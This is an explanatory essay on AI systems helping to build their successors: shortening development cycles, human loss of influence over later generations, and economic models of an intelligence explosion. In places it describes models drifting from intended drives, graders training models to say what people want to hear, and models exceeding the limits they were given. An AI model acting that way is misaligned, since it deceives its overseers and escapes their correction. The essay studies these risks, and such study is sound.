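# AI systems that design their successors: shorter development cycles and human influence over later generations

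## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI systems to help build the next ones. This work is called AI research and development, or AI R&D, and it includes everything that makes AI systems more capable, cheaper or safer, from proposing an idea to checking the result of an experiment. Some of the AI systems used for this work are coding assistants, which write, edit or test software for a developer. Others are agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running code and using other tools. A system produced partly or wholly by an earlier AI system is that system's successor. One worry is that new systems may arrive faster than people can follow. Another is that people may have less and less say over what those systems pursue.

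In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that if AI systems run the development of new AI systems, "humans will have less influence over how AIs behave". He reasoned that people who have lost control over what AI systems do will also lose control over the next generation's drives, meaning the lasting tendencies that determine what a system pursues or avoids. The term "drives" does not imply feelings. Raising a capable adult takes decades, but AI systems could produce new generations in "an arbitrarily short amount of time" by copying and editing their own code, perhaps thousands of times an hour. The systems least constrained by their original programmers would improve fastest and drift furthest, until the intentions behind the first design no longer mattered.

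The passage comes from the darker of two stories near the start of the paper. Hendrycks calls this story "fictional, speculative, hypothetical" and far from certain, but a few paragraphs earlier he calls it "realistic", so he does not consider it pure fantasy. In the brighter story, a laboratory named OpenMind finds a simple recipe for human-level AI, sells it cheaply enough to discourage rivals, and employs researchers so trustworthy that their good intentions shape nearly every advanced system. The stories differ mainly in who ends up deciding what AI systems are like. Most of the paper then argues that natural selection will act on competing AI systems. This selection would take many generations, but it would occur even if people built every one of them.

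Hendrycks has since restated the part about speed in two co-authored papers. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) imagine a single AI system that can do world-class AI research. If it were copied 10,000 times and each copy worked at 100 times human pace, many decades of progress might fit into a few months. They discuss influence in a different section, where they expect some AI systems to take charge of developing others and the whole process to become "further unmoored from human interests". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the 10,000 copies again but base their argument on a smaller speed-up, since even a tenfold one would put a decade of AI development into a year. The copies are nominally equivalent to a million researchers, but estimating how much of their labour would turn into progress requires economic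 models.

Both worries are much older than today's systems. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that a thinking machine "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good added the idea that machines would design their successors. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one, which he guessed would happen in 1978. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its standard form. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity will also design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" will follow. He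 also saw the problem of human influence. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He declined to guess the principles on which later machines would work.

### The argument in steps

A generation is one round of building, testing and putting to use a new AI system, whatever its version number. The development cycle is the time from the start of work on one generation to the start of work on the next. With those two terms, and with Hendrycks's order rearranged so that causes come before effects, the argument runs as follows:

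1. AI systems take over tasks in the development of new AI systems.
2. The work gets faster (speed).
3. The development cycle gets shorter, so generations follow each other sooner (speed).
4. People make fewer of the choices that shape each generation (influence).
5. The drives of later generations depart from what people intended (influence).

The argument branches after its first step, and each branch needs extra premises. AI systems speed up the work only if they save more time than people spend checking and fixing their output. Faster work alone is not enough to shorten the development cycle, because some stages do not speed up when coding does. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a large training run can take three months or more. The paper's 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and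 Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers.

The argument about human influence assumes that a company that hands over tasks also hands over choices, which it need not do. The final step also requires the AI systems to choose differently than people would have. A system that faithfully carried out its developers' intentions could make every decision itself and still give its successor the drives people wanted. The departure Hendrycks has in mind is value drift, a change in drives from one generation to the next that nobody chose.

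Either of the argument's two claims, that development cycles get shorter and that people lose influence over later generations, could be true without the other. Suppose coding agents finish in a week what used to take a team three months, while people still choose the data, the rewards and the release date. Generations would come faster without anyone giving up influence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI systems that speed up AI research, allows for this case. It uses one quantity for how much research productivity could rise with stronger AI, and another, between 0 and 1, for the fraction of that gain that gets through the research pipeline. The loop from AI to better AI can be nearly closed while people still participate substantially, as long as AI contributions are evaluated and integrated efficiently. Participation doesn't guarantee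 influence, though, since a team that spends its days approving code may decide nothing about what the new model will pursue.

Conversely, a company could let AI systems write the training examples, grade the answers and check the results, and still release only one model a year because training runs set the pace. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, that the risk of losing control does not depend on explosive acceleration and could begin to materialise today. Hendrycks himself describes human influence shrinking before AI systems had any role in development. Programmers once wrote explicit rules, later picked by hand the features a system should attend to, and later still let the system learn its own features from data. He observes that researchers who used to talk of "designing" AI systems now talk of "steering"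 them.

The branches affect each other. Short cycles leave less time for review, and Pistillo and colleagues expect reviewers facing large volumes of rapidly produced AI output either to approve it with little scrutiny or to pass the reviewing to more AI systems. The link is tighter in Hendrycks's story, where the least constrained systems also improve fastest. If that were generally true, a developer could keep its influence only by falling behind. This claim about unconstrained systems is one of the points where the argument could fail, and the story contains no evidence for it.

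Good's term "intelligence explosion" is the most common name for the extreme case in the speed branch of the argument. Chan, Winter and colleagues define it as an acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, while new ideas get harder to find. Whether the loop speeds up depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, the growth of automated research outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas and progress accelerates, but if r is below 1, the acceleration fades. Neither the definition of an intelligence explosion nor that of r involves drives. The paper discusses the loss of human oversight separately, as one of the possible consequences.

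### Where people's choices enter

Human influence over an AI system is the degree to which people's deliberate choices determine its drives and can still change them. Following one model from start to finish helps show what those choices are.

Work on a model begins with data, which includes text, computer code, images and, increasingly, material written by earlier models. People decide what to include, what to filter out and how much of each kind to use. The model then goes through pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. It learns to predict the data piece by piece, and each wrong prediction leads to small adjustments in its internal numbers. For this stage, people choose the model's design and size and decide whether to approve a training run that is expensive and hard to reverse. These choices mostly affect what the model will be able to do, while the data also affect what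 it will tend to do.

After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it receives and has no consistent way of responding to requests. Post-training gives it one through examples, feedback and rewards. Someone has to decide what good behaviour is, and some developers publish that decision, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. Of all the choices made in developing a model, this one comes closest to choosing its drives directly.

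A grader then turns the decision into scores. The grader may be a person, a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or another AI model. Training pushes the new model towards whatever the grader scores highly, which can differ from what the developers meant. Hendrycks gives the example of people who try to reward true answers. They can only reward answers they believe to be true, so they may train a model to tell them what they want to hear. People therefore choose the examples and the rewards, but training produces the drives. Human influence was incomplete in this sense before any AI system helped to build another, so the loss the argument predicts has to be measured from that starting point, not from full control.

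Testing comes next, and people choose what to look for, such as dangerous knowledge or a readiness to deceive, and what result would hold a model back. Release is the last choice in the cycle. Companies usually release a new model internally before they offer it to the public, and the internal release matters more for the design of successors. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that an improved system can go back into the research process almost at once, so it may be helping to build the next generation before anyone outside the company has used it.

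At each of these stages, an AI system can do the work without making the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish three things that a company can hand over: execution, review and decision-making. Execution is doing the work, such as filtering the pre-training data or supplying the reward signal in post-training. Review is checking the work and watching the agents that do it. They divide decision-making into direction-setting (which questions to study, which experiments to run) and authorisation (whether to approve a costly training run, release a model or weaken the oversight of agents).

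The division is useful, but it is unclear where drives are concerned. When an engineer tells an agent to remove low-quality text from the training data, the agent makes a very large number of smaller choices about which pages count as low-quality, and the new model learns from the combined result. An AI grader is a clearer example. Its job would be classed as executing work, yet each score it gives changes the model's behaviour a little. The share of code that AI systems write, already more than half at the leading companies, is therefore weak evidence about influence. Better evidence would be who wrote the grader's instructions and whether anyone would notice if the grader departed from them.

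Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that people who do less of the research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. A company might therefore keep every formal right of approval and still lose the second half of influence as defined here, the ability to change a system's drives afterwards.

### Three degrees of delegation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes automation of AI R&D as ranging from asking a chatbot for hypotheses to running a whole research pipeline with artificial researchers. This report sorts the evidence by three degrees of automation. In AI assistance, a person directs the work and makes the decisions, and the AI system does parts of it, possibly large parts. When AI leads under supervision, the system plans and carries out whole projects within goals that people have set, and people can correct or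 stop it. At the highest degree, an AI system builds its successor without people directing, executing, reviewing or approving any of the work.

Published scales of autonomy have more levels, but they agree fairly well on the important boundaries. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, reserves the label "AI-led" for systems that coordinate larger portions of a project and produce credible results without a person verifying each step. This criterion can be used to separate assisting from leading. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, sets the upper boundary by whether the AI system chooses the research objectives itself or only pursues objectives that people have defined. When contributors to that model rated the tasks involved in building it, they saw more scope for autonomy in operational tasks than in design, and their ratings ranged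 over several levels. A single label for a whole company or model can therefore hide large differences between tasks.

These degrees measure how much people intervene, not how capable the system is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a highly capable system may work under close supervision for safety or legal reasons. A company does not have to move up a degree when its system becomes more capable, although competition may push it to.

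At the highest degree, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, without people. This is also what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, though OpenAI allows for a weaker form in which people remain involved. A loop described as closed can also fall short of the strict sense. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has set out steps of AI adoption that end with "The loop is fully closed and most agents are kicked off by Claude", according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). He placed Anthropic one step below that and pushing towards it. People would still start some agents at the final step, and starting an agent is only one of the choices that a company could hand over.

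Whether Hendrycks's condition that AI systems "run" the efforts that develop new ones already holds therefore depends on what "run" means. If leading a project under supervision counts as running it, AI systems at the top companies already run some of the work. If running a project means that people no longer decide anything, the condition does not yet hold. Pistillo and colleagues expect it to hold soon, but find that people still set the broad direction of research and control the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop.

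## Raising a human compared with building an AI system

To support his claim about speed, Hendrycks contrasts the decades it takes to produce a working adult with the "arbitrarily short" time an AI generation might need. He adds that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime. Geneticists have measured the length of human generations, but AI generations are harder to measure because companies release many models, not all of which are new generations.

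### How long a human generation lasts

The human generation interval is the average age at which people conceive their children. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimates it at 26.9 years, with a standard error of 3.4 years. The average was 30.7 years for fathers and 23.2 for mothers.

Wang and colleagues estimated parents' ages in the past from genetic mutations, because the number and kinds of new mutations parents pass on change as they age. They first measured this relationship in 1,247 Icelandic families of two parents and a child, with known parental ages. They then grouped about 25 million genetic variants by estimated date of origin and worked out which parental ages would best explain the mix of mutations in each period. The average parental age rose to 29.8 years about 38,000 years ago and fell to 24.9 years about 6,400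 years ago.

This works only if the mix of mutations changed because parents' ages changed. *Limited role of generation time changes* tested that assumption and found that parental age explains only a limited part of the change. *Different historical generation intervals in human populations inferred from Neanderthal fragment lengths* instead used the length of the Neanderthal DNA fragments that people still carry, and found large and lasting differences in generation time between populations. The dispute matters for dating prehistoric migrations but hardly affects the comparison with AI systems, because even the lowest long-run average that Wang and colleagues give for a separate population is about 20 years.

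The generation interval is the time between generations, not the time it takes to raise a child. Parents can have a second child long before the first has grown up. The AI counterpart of the generation interval is therefore the development cycle, not the time a company spends building a single model.

### How far apart AI releases are

Companies rarely announce when they start work on a model, so release dates usually have to stand in for the development cycle. The table shows some of the main releases from OpenAI and from Anthropic's Opus line, with the gaps counted in calendar months.

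| Model | Release | Months since the previous model in the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 2 |

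A human generation is about 11 times as long as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 25 times as long as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. It is more than 160 times as long as the shortest gap in the table, the 60 days between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Hendrycks's larger numbers are still a long way off. At one release every 60 days, a person who lived to 80 would see fewer than 500. A million generations in the same lifetime would require a new one every 42 minutes, and a billion, one every two and a half seconds.

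A developer can't change a current model's drives by editing code, as the AI systems in Hendrycks's story do. The drives depend on billions of numbers learned in training, which nobody can read and rewrite line by line, so changing the drives usually means more training. A small round of post-training can be quick, and if every slightly altered copy counted as a generation, very short generations would already be possible. Training a new model from scratch takes much longer, since a large run alone can last months.

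### Why release dates are a poor measure

Most of the apparent acceleration in the OpenAI gaps of 29, 13 and 2 months comes from which models are in the table. OpenAI released other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o, and the last gap ends with a point update instead of a new whole-number version. Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the rollout began on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company built GPT-6.1 Astra in the meantime and decided not to release it, so a list of releases would miss at least one model that OpenAI developed.

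The Opus line has similar problems. The table puts five months between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) names Opus 4.8 as the predecessor, so the real gap was shorter. Opus 5 also wasn't Anthropic's strongest model. The company presented it as coming close to Claude Fable 5, which it already sold, at half the price. Counting every Anthropic release would shrink the gaps to about two weeks, because Opus 5 was the company's fourth model in two months (Constantin, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*, 2026).

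Companies choose names partly to sell products, and two names can refer to one model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it described them as "the same underlying model" with different safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Successive releases can also share a pre-trained model if the developer repeats only the post-training, and outsiders often can't tell when this has happened. Such a release may well have different drives from the one before it, but the developer has done only part of the work of building a new generation.

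A large laboratory can develop several models at once, so a two-month gap between releases also does not mean that it built the newer model in two months. In the same way, a factory can finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.2, the point at which the information in its training data ends. The model came out about five months later, and Anthropic released both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in between, so the company evidently had several models in progress.

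Finally, a release can come long after a model is ready. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, cites a post in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training start. The complaint is fair and applies to development cycles generally, because only the developer knows the date that matters most for measuring them.

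The main AI developers release new models every few months or faster, while human generations are decades apart. These releases don't show how much shorter the development cycle itself has become, or whether AI systems' own work shortened it.

### What a shorter cycle does to review

Suppose a company's staff can spend 1,200 hours a month checking new models. With a twelve-month development cycle, they can spend 14,400 hours on each generation, but with a two-month cycle they can spend only 2,400, because the same yearly hours are divided among six generations.

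Whether this matters depends on how much of the checking must be redone for each generation. Suppose a full check takes 6,000 hours. The company with the long cycle could do it more than twice, while the company with the short cycle would get through only 40 per cent before the next generation needed checking. To finish in time, the company with the short cycle could hire enough people to multiply its hours by two and a half. It could also reuse earlier test results for the other 60 per cent, but that is only safe if the new model behaves in much the same way as the old one.

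The amount of change per generation also matters, since a faster cycle clearly weakens review only if each generation changes as much as before. If six short cycles divide up the same year's progress, each new model differs less from the last. Checking six small steps may then be as easy as checking one large one, or easier, because staff can trace a problem to a more recent change. But if each two-month cycle brings as much change as a twelve-month cycle used to, the same staff have six times as much to understand in a year.

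AI systems can do some of the checking, and some of it is already automated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an audit that tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios, far more than people could run by hand in the 60 days after Opus 5. Letting AI systems also decide what the audit looks for and how to respond to a bad result would solve the shortage of human hours for review, but it would remove much of the human influence that the review was meant to protect.

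Extra staff cannot always replace time, either, because some faults appear only after people have used a model for a while, and outside testers need time with it before they can report. A waiting period would guarantee some of that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. In the example above, 14 days would allow 560 hours of checking, and 60 to 90 days would allow 2,400 to 3,600. Even 90 days would be too short for a full check, though it would be longer than the interval between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

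### What developers can do that parents cannot

Slow generations do not by themselves give people much control over their successors, although Hendrycks's comparison may suggest that they do. Parents have never had anything like full control over what their children want. Wang and colleagues studied a period of some 10,000 human generations, and in none of them could parents choose a child's values the way a developer chooses training data. A child inherits genes that nobody selected and learns from relatives, teachers, friends and strangers. Children also argue back, and many grow up to reject what their parents taught them.

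A developer has much more control than a parent. Besides choosing the data and the rewards, it can run copies of the model through situations that would be dangerous or cruel to arrange for a child. It can compare the copies' behaviour with that of the previous model and retrain if it dislikes the result. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond the limits it has been given. If that is right, the company changed a tendency of its models in the direction it wanted, in one of the shortest gaps in the table. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the company acknowledges that its alignment testing still has limits.

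A developer can also refuse to release a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", in the company's words, quoted by Bloomberg. The company acted before release on a judgement about what the system tends to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats developers' willingness to hold back a model as one of three things that decide whether people lose control of it. The other two are how carefully developers train it and how well they can look inside it. Amodei runs a company that sells such models and has reason to present the risk as manageable, but his list does identify powers that parents lack.

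These powers help only if people use them instead of leaving the choices to AI systems. A child's resistance to design also helps limit the harm from parents' mistakes, which mostly affect one family and which teachers or friends may correct. A developer's mistake goes into every copy of the model, and it can carry over to the next model if that model is trained with the same flawed data or grader.

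### Overlapping generations

Human generations overlap. Children grow up among parents and grandparents, and new adults join workplaces and electorates a few at a time, while older people still hold most positions of authority. Schools, courts and legislatures therefore have decades to respond to a generation that differs from the last.

AI generations also overlap, but the overlap does less to slow change. TecAdmin gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2, so customers can keep using it for at least a year. A company that finds a fault in a new model can return to the old one. But at one release every two months, six newer models would come out during that year, and twelve during the two years a legislature might take to pass a law.

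In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the speed of AI progress with the slowness of political institutions. Within four years, he writes, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Four years is about a seventh of a human generation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Human institutions have never needed such a policy for new generations of people, because children grow up slowly without one. In AI development, long training runs provide some delay for now, but any further delay requires a decision by developers or governments.

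## Economic models of AI research that speeds itself up

Release dates cannot show whether AI systems' own work is shortening the development cycle. Economists instead model how research improves AI and work out when this process would speed itself up. Most of these models cover software (the algorithms, data and code behind an AI system) and hold the stock of computer chips fixed. Adding chips takes years of manufacturing and construction.

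Many technologies help improve themselves. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design programs, but this has not caused explosive growth in the chip industry. Chan and colleagues think AI research could differ because AI systems might eventually do nearly all the work of building their successors. In the supplement to their paper on the intelligence explosion, they estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. Those chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than current systems do.

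### The model and a worked example

To weigh this growing workforce against the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, the supplement takes an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A stands for software quality and t for time, so dA/dt is the speed at which software quality improves. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly extra labour speeds up the work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of quality halves the percentage growth the same team can achieve.

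Chan and colleagues then suppose that AI systems do all the research. If somebody halves the computing that a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so research labour grows in proportion to software quality. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a fixed number. (They assume the same proportionality when models get more capable instead of cheaper to run, but call that assumption potentially questionable.) Putting kA in place of E gives

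dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another fixed number, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of software quality, or the pace of progress, as c × A^(λ−β). The pace rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, defined as λ/β, is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated these quantities for three fields of AI research from historical data. Their central estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes new ideas harder to find, which alone would roughly halve the pace of progress, but it also doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the pace by about 2.6. The pace therefore rises by 31 per cent, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.

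Chan and colleagues set the length of the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The pace reaches ten times its starting value between the eighth and ninth doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months. At ten times the present pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The 17 months are counted from the day AI systems take over all AI research, which has not happened yet.

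The doublings in this example shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months, at which point the equation gives infinite software quality. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics breaks down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a top speed. The example is fragile because the tenfold pace arrives only two months before the equation stops making sense.

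The value of λ is also unusually high. Other versions of the equation cap it at 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and β were 0.72, r would be the same, but progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, and how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them.

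Finally, the tenfold figure refers to software alone. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If so, software progress at ten times its present pace, with a fixed stock of chips, would make overall AI progress about five times as fast as it is now.

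### What happens if r is below 1

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but two of their three 90 per cent credible intervals include values below it. The intervals, each of which has a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value according to the analysis, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21.

If β stays at 1.01 but λ is only 0.76, r is about 0.75 and each doubling of software quality takes 19 per cent longer than the one before. The table gives the length of selected doublings in both cases, starting from 4.5 months.

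| Doubling of software quality | r about 1.39 | r about 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 12.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 18.0 |
| All nine together | 17 | 89 |

In the slower case, software still becomes 512 times better, but this takes about seven and a half years, and by then the pace of improvement has fallen to a fifth of what it was.

Progress could still be fast for a time with r below 1, because full automation might bring a sudden jump in research labour, which the table leaves out. If labour rose tenfold at once, the pace in the slower case would jump to nearly six times today's and then decline. Software quality would double ten times in about 19 months before the pace fell back to its present level, provided nothing else slowed progress. The size of the jump therefore matters, as well as r, in estimating how fast new systems could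 arrive in the next few years.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If AI systems supplied almost unlimited labour while the number of chips stayed the same, research might stall for lack of experiments. How serious this is depends on how well labour can replace computing, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for fewer experiments, for example by designing them better. If σ is below 1, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, labour or computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an intelligence explosion with σ below 1 would require new ideas to get easier to find over time, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

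They estimated σ from how far AI companies shifted their spending towards computing as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they found a σ of 2.58, which would make labour a good replacement for computing. They then repeated the analysis assuming that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which get more expensive as the models grow. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

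The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu based their figures for research computing on one press report, which put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at a third of its training computing, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The two sources may define research and training computing differently. A wrong ratio would not affect either value of σ if it was equally wrong every year, but if the true ratio changed a lot, both values could be off, and the one near zero could be off by more.

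Eth and Davidson reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips could support more and more experiments. But better algorithms also make the largest models more efficient to train. If a developer uses the saving to train a stronger model with the same amount of computing, an experiment at full scale needs as much computing as before. The reply therefore works only if experiments well below full scale remain informative. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve the predictions, but they regard the evidence on computing as mixed.

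Even a real compute bottleneck might take effect late. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula in which labour and computing are only moderately hard to substitute for each other. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. The acceleration would therefore end, but at that speed a year's worth of software progress would take 12 days, which is more than enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

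### Data

The supply of internet text for training models is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028, according to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite. Developers have partly got round this by training models on tasks that a computer can check, such as solving mathematical problems and writing programs. AI research has plenty of such tasks, since an agent can change training code and measure whether training got faster. Biology has fewer, because feedback has to come from slow and expensive physical experiments.

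A shortage of data might do little to stop AI research from speeding itself up, but it could leave AI systems with uneven abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with improving algorithms, from the broad ones that matter for most of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to accelerate. AI systems could become excellent at making training cheaper but stay mediocre at judging whether a new model pursues what its developers wanted, since nobody has a test that measures this clearly.

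### Tasks that resist automation

The 17-month example starts from full automation, which may never happen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead models AI research as a large number of tasks, all of them necessary, with AI systems taking over more and more of them but never all. Progress feeds back through both capability (the share of tasks that AI systems can do at all) and efficiency (how much research they get out of a given amount of computing).

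Neither greater efficiency nor greater capability is enough alone to cause an explosion. With the values Tadepalli uses, if AI systems could do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI systems could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Only greater capability can raise this limit, but without greater efficiency, the same computing power would be spread too thinly across more tasks. An explosion can happen without full automation, but only if the human share of the work shrinks fast enough while efficiency grows fast enough.

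Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each channel, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95 per cent intervals that extend down to 0.60 and 0.45. When he drew values at random from the uncertain ranges, 49 per cent of the draws led to an explosion. The share is close to half mainly because the efficiency estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

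The model leaves out any shortage of computing for training and experiments, so the 49 per cent applies only if there is no such shortage. The capability estimate also has a weakness, because Tadepalli derives it from the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this measure could go to infinity if a system merely became perfectly reliable at one fairly narrow kind of computer task, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job. However, Tadepalli's estimate would have to be more than three times too high for capability to fall below the threshold.

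### How reliable the estimates of r are

Ho and Whitfill argue that this debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. One problem is that AI companies rapidly increased their computing throughout the period the estimates cover. Some algorithms, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only with a lot of computing and fairly small gains otherwise. If part of the progress that researchers credit to better software depended on having more chips, r would be lower in a software-only explosion, where by definition the supply of chips does not grow.

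Other errors have the opposite effect. Most estimates of r cover only pre-training and leave out gains from post-training and from the tools that models use. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of weaker researchers can replace the best ones, AI systems that become more capable add more to research than the standard equation allows for.

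Counting researchers introduces errors of unknown direction. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields if the field is defined too narrowly and includes irrelevant people if it is defined too broadly. Economists developed these equations for economies that grow a few per cent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that the equations may not hold for the far faster growth of an intelligence explosion.

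Ho and Whitfill propose running experiments. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, an AI company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. As a cheaper substitute, it could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

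Cunningham and colleagues try to apply the theory to the present. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities would keep improving faster and faster without any growth in staff, training computing or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find from past models that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They also estimate that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so each 1 per cent gain in efficiency takes about 1 per cent more effort. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a gain of 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point.

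The actual gain per point appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point. Their rough calculation suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

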